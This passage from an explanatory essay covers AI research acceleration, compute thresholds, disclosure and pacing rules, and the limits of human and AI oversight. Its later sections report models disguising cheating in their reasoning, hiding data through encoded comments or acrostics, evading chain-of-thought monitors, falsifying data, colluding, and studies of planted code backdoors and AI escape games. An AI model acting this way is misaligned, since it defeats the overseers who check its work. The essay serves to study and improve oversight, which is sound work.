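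Experiments are a more lasting limit. Suppose a team needs three months to find a promising treatment in the literature and two years to test it. A machine that did all the reading instantly would shorten the project from 27 months to 24, or by about 11 percent. More chips and better algorithms wouldn't shorten the trial, because patients take time to respond. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much if experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation still take as long as they do now.

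Combined knowledge could help more by improving the choice of experiments. If one trial in ten now succeeds and a machine could raise that to one in three, the same laboratories would produce more than three times as many treatments. A higher success rate could increase the number of treatments at most tenfold, since every trial would then succeed, though the treatments might also be better. Patients would benefit greatly, but only over years, as the trials finished.

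### A jump or a one-time gain

The written record offers a one-time gain, and developers have already taken much of it. Models acquired their broad knowledge over several years, and a new system can't gain much over them by training on the same text. The content overhang that Bostrom imagined has therefore largely disappeared.

A smaller overhang probably remains in connections that nobody has made between published facts. Because the papers already exist, a system that became good at finding and judging such connections could work through them in weeks. In mathematics and software, that might produce a sudden burst of finished results, and OpenAI's manuscripts may turn out to be an early example. In most other sciences, it would produce a long list of good experiments that would have to wait for laboratories to carry them out. People would also have to check results that crossed several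 specialties. Once the system had found the best connections, further progress would depend on new facts.

So combined knowledge is unlikely to cause a general jump by itself, but it could make a jump from better software larger. In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth much as ideas becoming harder to find does. The estimates of r, the returns to research effort, come from human researchers who carry that burden. AI researchers that could copy each other's knowledge would carry much less of it, so their r might be higher. The difference may be small in AI research, which is young enough for a newcomer to reach the frontier in a few years. But several estimates of r are so close to 1 that even a small difference could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

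## How much warning would regulators and the public get on each route?

Hardware growth is the easiest to see coming because it takes years and involves many suppliers, lenders and local authorities. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended the filing for its initial public offering. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, and much of the rest runs to 2045, so anyone can see roughly what the company plans for years ahead. The press also reports smaller deals. In early November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had reached a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators about six weeks earlier, although Reuters could not verify the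 report.

These figures show how much computing power a company will have, but they reveal little about how it will use that power. If a developer moves half its chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, its data centres use about as much electricity as before. A jump in chip efficiency might not change electricity use either, since chips ten times as efficient would do ten times the work on the same supply. A chipmaker would advertise such a gain, but a company that designed chips for its own use might not disclose it. If the jump in intelligence came from running a better algorithm on chips already installed, construction and power use would give no warning.

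### Why better algorithms weaken compute thresholds

Regulators can't easily tell how capable a model will be before it exists, but a developer can work out in advance how much computation its training will take. The EU's AI Act uses this measure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess the model's risks, and report serious incidents.

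If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a model as capable as GPT-4 would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train instead of 2 × 10^25. Its training compute would fall from twice the EU's threshold to a fifth of it, so the presumption would no longer apply. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP to keep covering such models by the same margin. At 2025 prices, the training would cost about $1.3 million instead of $13 million, so many more organizations could afford it.

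If efficiency doubles every eight months, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years, so regulators would have some time to revise the rule. A new kind of algorithm could bring the same gain in one step. The brain-like system that Byrnes imagines would need only 2 × 10^22 FLOP to reach human level, one five-hundredth of the threshold.

Companies that train far above the threshold would remain covered, but their training figures wouldn't reveal the jump. If a company trains two models with 10^26 FLOP each and makes its training methods ten times more efficient in between, it reports the same computation both times, although the second model is as good as one that would previously have taken 10^27 FLOP. A threshold on training computation also misses improvements made without training, such as the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

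The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve and can designate a model that falls below it. But it has to know about the improvement first, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep their best algorithms secret. The threshold is still an easy way to decide which companies to question.

### Combined expertise and networks of agents

A system that had learned to connect distant fields might look ordinary on tests that examine one field at a time. Humanity's Last Exam has about 25 questions for each of its hundred or so subjects. A hundred subjects form 4,950 pairs, so a test with 25 questions on each pair would need about 124,000, written by people who knew both subjects, and such people are rare. Outsiders may therefore first notice the ability through its results. When OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts, for example, it had not yet released the model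 that wrote them.

The ability might also be spread across several systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents with limited but complementary skills. AGI here means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Testing each agent separately could miss it, and so could a compute threshold. If 100 companies each trained a specialist agent with 10^24 FLOP, every agent would be well below the EU's limit, although the total would be 10^26. The jump might then come from a better way for agents to find, instruct and pay each other, without any new model.

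Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with one another in controlled markets, with rules for transactions, records that auditors can inspect, and reputations that agents can lose. Those records might also give some warning, for instance by showing that agents from different companies had suddenly begun completing much longer projects together. There is little evidence yet that a network of agents would outperform the best single model, though most of the teams that Kim and colleagues tested had little expertise to combine.

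### Anthropic's threshold decision

Companies use their newest systems internally first, so AI could take over much of their research before anyone outside knew. Chan and colleagues add that current reporting laws either don't cover this use adequately or don't specify which figures companies should report. In November 2026, Anthropic gave unusually clear public notice that AI was speeding up its research, but in a document for investors.

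The notice concerns a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls its "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling, so the company can act on a forecast.

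Zinner compared successive versions of the share documents with the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that Anthropic had changed its public position within about two weeks.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed one in the past until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
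| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because the system card assesses one model and the filing assesses where the research is heading. A forecast can also give earlier warning than a measurement, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has accelerated, the research behind them is already finished. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, nearly four months before the second amendment, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

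The forecast is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic published the filing because it wanted to sell shares, which requires telling investors about serious risks, so a company that stayed private might have published nothing.

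At the threshold, Anthropic's policy is to record all critical development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on the company's own account.

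### What companies would have to disclose

Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies whose systems are the most capable at AI research to send standard reports to governments and independent auditors. Some of the figures would help establish whether a software intelligence explosion is likely. For example, companies would disclose how they divide research spending among people, computation for experiments, and computation for running AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate r, but have very few of them so far.

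Other figures would help detect an explosion that had already begun, such as AI's share of research contributions and the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they decide to use AI more widely in their own research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might go further by placing independent evaluators inside some companies, as American regulators already do at nuclear power stations.

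Progress during an explosion would be too fast for ordinary lawmaking, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare powers beforehand and use them when evidence arrives. A government could allow further development only if a company monitored its automated research properly, or limit how much capabilities rise in a given period. It could also arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research, and require companies to run risky tests on networks with no outside connection. To steer research towards safety, Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes and access to computation.

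Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed disclosure standard in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research from people to AI agents, including reviewing the work and deciding what to do next.

Proponents of a reporting standard argue that companies now publish whatever figures they choose, and that many of these will soon be uninformative. AI already writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so that share can hardly rise further, even if much else changes. OpenAI reports 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday in its research organization, but nobody can compare this with Anthropic's share of work led by AI. The proposed standard focuses on review and decisions, which people still partly control.

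| Question for regulators | What a company would report |
|---|---|
| Does anyone catch faulty AI work? | The share of deliberately planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss |
| How soon do people step in? | The time from an AI agent's action to a flag, to human review, and to a fix |
| How far does AI direct the research? | The level of automation for each type of task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task |
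| What could agents do without permission? | The computation they can spend on their own experiments, and their access to training runs and tests |
| Which decisions do people keep? | A list of reserved decisions, how often people reject planted bad proposals, and any case in which an agent made such a decision |

The third row is there because an average can hide an area where AI is already improving AI with very little human direction. Suppose a company has ten equally large lines of research. If AI leads all the work in one and 18 percent in each of the others, the company would report an average of about 26 percent, the same figure that Anthropic gave for August.

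Planting flaws to test reviewers has precedents. For example, the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see how often staff spot them. Pistillo and colleagues concede that reviewers probably do better in such tests than in practice, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Pistillo and colleagues want CAISSI, the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force to quickly write a first version of the standard. Companies could report confidentially to the government, publish the information in the safety reports that state laws already require, or both. Independent assessors would check the results. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough. They point out that METR's report contained redactions and that a planned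 check on how much computation Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped partway through the project.

### A wait before new models join the research

Disclosure would tell regulators about an acceleration but would not slow it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules for the overall pace of progress.

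The speed limit would require a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that safety work would be exempt. To control the overall pace, Amodei prefers limits on capability to caps on computation. Capability limits would still work if algorithms became more efficient, but they require reliable tests. He proposes no specific values for these limits.

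Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay.

A wait lengthens the generation time, because a new model can't help produce its successor until the wait is over. The table shows how many generations fit into a year if each one begins only when the previous one is being used in the research.

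| Training time | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The wait makes the most difference when training is fast. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year. This rules out the endlessly shrinking generation times that Ord describes, but growth could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger gain than the last.

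The table overstates the effect because the company can continue its research during the wait with its previous model, which may be only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a takeoff model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not achieve this.

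Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock found.

A better argument for the wait is that it gives people time to examine a new model before it influences the next one. Sixty days might be enough to find a serious fault if evaluators have full access and the authority to extend the wait. Without that access and authority, the wait would only delay the company's use of the model by two months. The law would also have to define what counts as a new model, because developers can keep improving an existing one through further training, and a series of small updates might never trigger the wait.

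### Secrecy, enforcement, rivals and the power of regulators

Companies worry that disclosure would help their competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for the redactions in METR's report. Confidential reports to regulators would largely solve this, but the public would have to trust the agency that read them. The agency could at least announce when a company had crossed a threshold.

Enforcing a wait would be harder than requiring a report, because permitted and forbidden work can look the same. During the wait, a company could use its new model for safety research on the same chips it uses to develop the next one. Some work serves both purposes, such as building a tool that finds errors in training code, which makes the next model safer and gets it finished sooner. Inspectors outside the building couldn't tell permitted work from forbidden work, but embedded evaluators might. NDTV Profit's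 *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's plan to give such evaluators access to offices, internal systems and risk assessments, and the freedom to publish their findings with limited exceptions.

Evaluators in one company can't show that the others are complying. Scientific American reports Anthropic as saying that a slowdown would hold only if the leading laboratories all took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Competition makes this difficult even within one country. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's October filing to mean that it would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait and postponed training run suggest that it will accept some delay on its own, but a legal requirement would put the most careful company at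 less of a disadvantage.

A national law wouldn't bind developers abroad. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models lag the best closed ones by four months, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek make some of the strongest open models. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculate is about as long as that lag. Amodei would therefore combine the law with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres. He also wants an agreement with China, but acknowledges the risk of secret violations. Governments could probably detect a large new data centre in another country, but would be much less likely to detect a better algorithm on chips already installed there, so an agreement limited to hardware wouldn't cover the fastest route.

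Some critics worry more about the regulator. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He objects that Amodei says a great deal about making AI trustworthy and nothing about the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but this only partly answers the objection, because a newcomer would face the full rules as soon as it caught up.

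Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Publishing the criteria for a delay and having independent evaluators check the evidence would make that harder. A duty to report gives officials much less power than the authority to stop a training run, so governments could introduce it first.

Other critics want much stronger action. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a ban is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. A ban would need the same access to companies as a waiting period, because someone would have to establish that a system was approaching the limit while it was still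 in the laboratory.

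## Can people still check the work of a system produced by each route?

Inspectors with full access to a company would still have to understand what its systems were doing and judge whether the results were right. Each route makes this harder in a different way. A system built on a new algorithm may reason in a form that existing tools can't interpret. A system with faster or more plentiful hardware produces more work than people have time to read, and one that combines the knowledge of many experts makes claims that no single person knows enough to judge. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems, often with help from AI.

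### Reading a model's reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text in which it works through a problem. Reading it can reveal things that the model's actions don't. For example, if a model does badly on a test, its answers look the same whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, recommended further work on monitoring chains of thought but warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

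In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains why a model's written reasoning might be honest. OpenAI rewards a model for its results and tries not to reward or punish its reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. If developers punished suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down but still act on them.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the method worked much less well on Astra, the company's newest model. In the tests, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done. In one kind of test, the researchers added a hint to a problem, and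 the monitor had to tell whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score depended on both how many influenced answers the monitor caught and how many uninfluenced ones it correctly left unflagged, so it couldn't do well by flagging everything.

When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, it usually did worse with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but not in every test. On some coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Astra described its cheating as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was getting round a restriction.

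A monitor that was given only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the hint it had been given. But in another test, where the researchers told both models to smuggle confidential figures out in a document, Astra got the better score because it was worse at hiding them. It usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler tricks such as acrostics.

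Astra also has much more control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of such control as reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning probably can't disguise it. Researchers measure this control by adding an instruction to a problem, such as to reason only in lowercase letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

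Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

Some evidence is also reassuring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that takes a lot of thought should still leave traces. Most of the evasion occurred after researchers told the model to evade. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

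Low rates of misbehaviour are harder to interpret when a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 0.17 percent of runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 percent for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of all samples across Apollo's tests. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

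### Why tests may not carry over to a new design

Astra's architecture is also partly new. OpenAI used a looped transformer for part of the model, which Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor*. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. When it reasons, it writes out text and feeds that text back in for the next step. A looped transformer sends the token through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything.

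If a network has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 four times, it does 120 layers of work for every token, twice as much as it would without the repeats, and nobody can read the intermediate results as text. An ordinary network with 120 layers would do as much unwritten work. For both kinds, the concern is how much reasoning can happen between one written token and the next.

Studies Kahn cites found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computation, so companies have a strong reason to use them. OpenAI says it limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that it is "quite confident" the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Several safety researchers were more worried about competitors taking the technique further than about Astra.

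Pachocki gives other reasons why reading the chain of thought is becoming less reliable. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out. They also mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too.

A more radical change of algorithm could make a chain-of-thought monitor useless. The brain-like system that Byrnes imagines might not write out any reasoning for the monitor to read. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that examine a network's internal activity instead of its text. But developers train such a monitor on a particular kind of network, so for a new design they would have to rebuild it and find known cases of deception in that design to test it on.

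People could still test the behaviour of any system that can act, but the results might mean something different. Suppose years of experience showed that transformers that pass a certain test cause a serious incident once in a million tasks. Nobody would know the rate for a new design that passed the same test. If the system also kept learning while people used it, test results might be out of date within days.

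OpenAI says it won't accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't say where that limit is. A gradual change of design would give researchers time to develop replacements for the lost monitoring. If one training run took a new method from apparently useless to superhuman, researchers would have to start developing them after the system existed.

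### More work than people can read

Pistillo and colleagues used company disclosures to estimate how much AI work people still review. Anthropic's monitoring system flags one or two of every thousand transcripts, each of which records one session of an AI agent's work. That comes to about 100,000 flags a week, and people review about 50 of them.

100,000 flags / 1 to 2 flags per 1,000 transcripts = 50 to 100 million transcripts a week

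50 reviews / 50 to 100 million transcripts = 0.00005 to 0.0001 percent

People read between one in two million and one in a million sessions on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, an estimated one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 internal coding sessions went to people for review. These figures don't show which company is more careful, because Anthropic's covers only that one platform and the companies may count sessions differently.

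These shares would be less worrying if the monitors reliably flagged the right cases, since people don't need to read millions of harmless sessions. But at Anthropic, AI also filters and summarizes the flags before anyone sees them, and only one in 2,000 reaches a person. The company says it has not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review.

If reading a transcript takes ten minutes, about 420 full-time employees could read every flagged transcript, while reading every transcript would take between 210,000 and 420,000. A large company could therefore employ enough people to read all the flagged transcripts, but not enough to read every transcript. If better hardware let it run ten times as many agents, reading the flagged transcripts alone would take about 4,200 people.

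Faster agents also leave people less time to stop a mistake. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. In those 2.5 hours, an agent ten times as fast could do work that would take today's agents 25 hours. A large incident could also create a backlog of reviews. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 new flags would take almost two years to clear, though a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

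Companies have a strong incentive to remove people from the process. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, so without the wait they would take about a fifth as long.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes reserving human attention for decisions. Computers would check every change to a program wherever possible, and a person would have the final say on any change that alters an earlier decision or the behavior one part of the program guarantees to another. People's workload would then grow with the number of such decisions instead of the total number of changes. If agents made 10,000 changes a week and 20 of them involved such decisions, people would review those 20.

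This is a sensible division of labour, but someone has to recognize which changes contain a decision, and an agent could hide one in a routine edit. People may also approve whatever they are offered. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant had an AI agent secretly assigned to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time.

### A claim that spans three fields

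More reviewers don't necessarily help when each one understands only part of a claim. Suppose an AI system concludes that the standard dose of an existing drug would stop a virus from spreading in a hospital. It gives the following argument:

- In cell cultures, 2 micrograms of the drug per millilitre reduce the production of virus by 90 percent.
- The standard dose produces a concentration of 2 micrograms per millilitre in a patient's blood.
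- Each patient infects three others on average. If treatment made patients 90 percent less infectious, each would infect only 0.3 others, and the outbreak would die out.

The hospital asks a virologist, a pharmacologist and an epidemiologist to check one point each. All three correctly find their point sound, but the conclusion is wrong. In blood, 95 percent of this drug sticks to proteins and can't enter cells, while the cell cultures contained almost no protein. Patients therefore have only 0.1 micrograms of active drug per millilitre, a twentieth of the concentration that worked in the laboratory.

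The argument also assumes that a patient who produces 90 percent less virus is 90 percent less infectious, which nobody on the panel checked. If infectiousness fell by only half, each patient would still infect 1.5 others and the outbreak would keep growing.

Both errors are easy to understand once pointed out. A good pharmacologist would probably notice the first if she saw the virologist's methods, but the hospital sent her only the part about doses. A better panel would make someone responsible for every quantity that passes from one field to another. That person would check whether "2 micrograms per millilitre" measures the same thing in the laboratory and in the patient.

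### Splitting the task, debate, proof and weak-to-strong training

One remedy is for the supervisor to have an AI break a hard question into easier ones, and to repeat this until a person or a trusted model can check each answer. The supervisor then combines the answers. In the hospital example, the smaller questions would have to include whether the two concentrations measure the same thing. Otherwise, splitting the task would repeat the panel's mistake.

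Splitting work into parts helps when there is a lot to check, because many reviewers can check different parts at once. But the more parts there are, the more likely it is that at least one check is wrong. If an argument has 100 parts and each check is right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all the checks are right is 37 percent. Some judgments are also hard to split, such as whether a research direction is promising.

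Debate is better suited to claims that span several fields. The supervisor assigns opposite answers to two copies of a strong model. Each copy argues for its answer and against the other's, and a weaker judge picks a winner. If developers also train the models on these debates, they reward the winner, so the models learn to find flaws in each other's arguments. In the hospital example, one model would argue that the drug works and the other would point out how much of it sticks to proteins. The judge could then settle the main dispute by looking up one measurement, without mastering three sciences.

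The hope is that a false claim will have a flaw that a strong opponent can show to a weaker judge. This may fail if the flaw takes years of training to understand, or if neither model detects it.

People can check a formal proof without following the system's reasoning. They first write the claim in a formal language such as Lean, and the AI searches for a proof that a simple program can check. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a computer-checked solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents wrote 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Because a program checks the proof, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement expresses the original problem, as they must for OpenAI's other computer-checked manuscripts.

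Proof is the best remedy when an AI's reasoning is unreadable or its output is too large for people to review, because the proof checker works the same way however the AI found the proof. But proof applies only to claims that people can state formally, and they may leave out something they want. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list but requires only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this requirement. The person forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Proof also can't establish how much of a drug sticks to proteins in the blood, because somebody has to measure that.

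Developers use weak-to-strong training to teach a strong model good behaviour that its supervisor can't fully check. The supervisor, either a weaker model or a person, labels examples as good or bad, and developers train the stronger model on those labels. They hope the stronger model will learn the behaviour the labels were meant to teach and not copy the supervisor's mistakes.

Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels can work if the supervisor's mistakes are scattered. Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 computer programs as safe or unsafe and gets 200 wrong at random. The simplest rule that fits most of the labels may still be the correct one, so the strong model could become more accurate than its supervisor. But if all 200 mistakes involve programs with the same subtle fault, the model may learn to label programs with that fault as safe. The method could help with systems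 whose reasoning nobody can read, because it needs only their answers. But it can't verify a particular answer afterwards, so developers would need another method to find out whether the training had worked.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as systems become more capable than their overseers. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, the Houdini. They then gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess:

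Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H - G) / 400))

G is the Guard's rating in that game, and H is the Houdini's. The Guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal and 9 percent of the time if the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

They also compared these ratings with a general rating of each model, based on how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it plays perfectly. Models' skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern. The overseer would have an advantage on a task where skill at deception levels off before skill at detection.

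The table gives their estimates for a system 400 points above its overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

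Debate adds almost nothing at this gap, even though its rate is the highest, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 percent of the time. The other rates generally fall further as the gap grows. More encouragingly, on one set of factual questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which their experiment didn't test.

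Backdoor Code had the opposite pattern. More capable models were much better at planting faults but only slightly better at finding them. They were better at planting faults because they more often wrote a hidden fault that worked. Once a fault worked, a more capable model was no more likely than a less capable one to get it past the Guard.

The estimates in the table already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally capable. The chance that every check succeeds depends on the number of steps:

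| Steps | General gap at each step | Success at each step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps help at first, but each extra step adds another chance to fail. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would be best.

Nested oversight therefore suits a continuous acceleration better than a discontinuity, because it needs intermediate models and a single large step doesn't provide them. If a new algorithm raised ability by 800 points at once, people in this example would have only the 9 percent chance in the first row.

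Faster generations also give oversight more chances to fail in a given period. Engels and colleagues calculate how long people could expect to keep control if every round of oversight carried the same risk of permanent failure. At a risk of 1 percent per round, the chance of having avoided failure falls to half after 69 rounds. That takes about 17 years if each generation lasts 90 days, but 16 months if each lasts a week. A waiting period between generations would therefore help people keep control for longer, even if it didn't improve the checks.

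The researchers used models from early 2025 and told them to behave deceptively, so the percentages aren't forecasts for current systems. They played only single rounds and calculated the results of nested oversight from those. The hidden faults in the experiments were also simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

OpenAI's later tests of Astra are more realistic. In one, researchers started from employees' coding sessions and told the model to complete the normal task while secretly carrying out another, such as disabling a monitor. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that saw only its chain of thought. Monitors that also saw its actions caught much more. An overseer's success therefore depends on its capability and also on what it can see, which the general ratings leave out.

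### Whether AI reviewers can keep pace

Only AI could review tens of millions of transcripts a week, and AI reviewers have two advantages. The chips that run more workers can also run more reviewers, so a company can keep the ratio between them constant. Reviewers can also improve along with the systems they check. In all four games that Engels and colleagues studied, more capable models made better Guards. OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's work with tools inside the company, and is extending similar monitoring to its customers.

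The main objection to using AI reviewers is that they may share the faults of the systems they review. Companies often build both from similar models and train them on much of the same text. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 10 percent of serious errors. If a second also misses 10 percent, independently of the first, the two together miss only 1 percent. But if half of the errors the first one misses are undetectable by any model of that kind, two reviewers miss just over 5 percent, and adding more of them can't bring the rate below 5 percent.

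This matters most when combined expertise produces a claim that people can't judge for themselves. If the available studies all make the same mistake about a drug, the debaters and the judge may all have learned it. A strong model might also deliberately exploit a reviewer's blind spots, or persuade another copy of itself not to report a problem. Pistillo and colleagues consider shared blind spots and collusion to be risks for the monitors companies use now.

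Developers can reduce the overlap by using reviewers with different designs and training data, though these may be less capable. Ordinary software tests, formal proofs and new measurements are better because they don't depend on any model's judgment. For the remaining work, people can carefully review a random sample themselves and compare their findings with the AI reviews. If they find no serious mistake in 3,000 randomly chosen AI reviews, the rate across all the AI reviews is probably below one in 1,000. The sample doesn't have to grow with the amount of work, but people have to be able to recognize a serious mistake.

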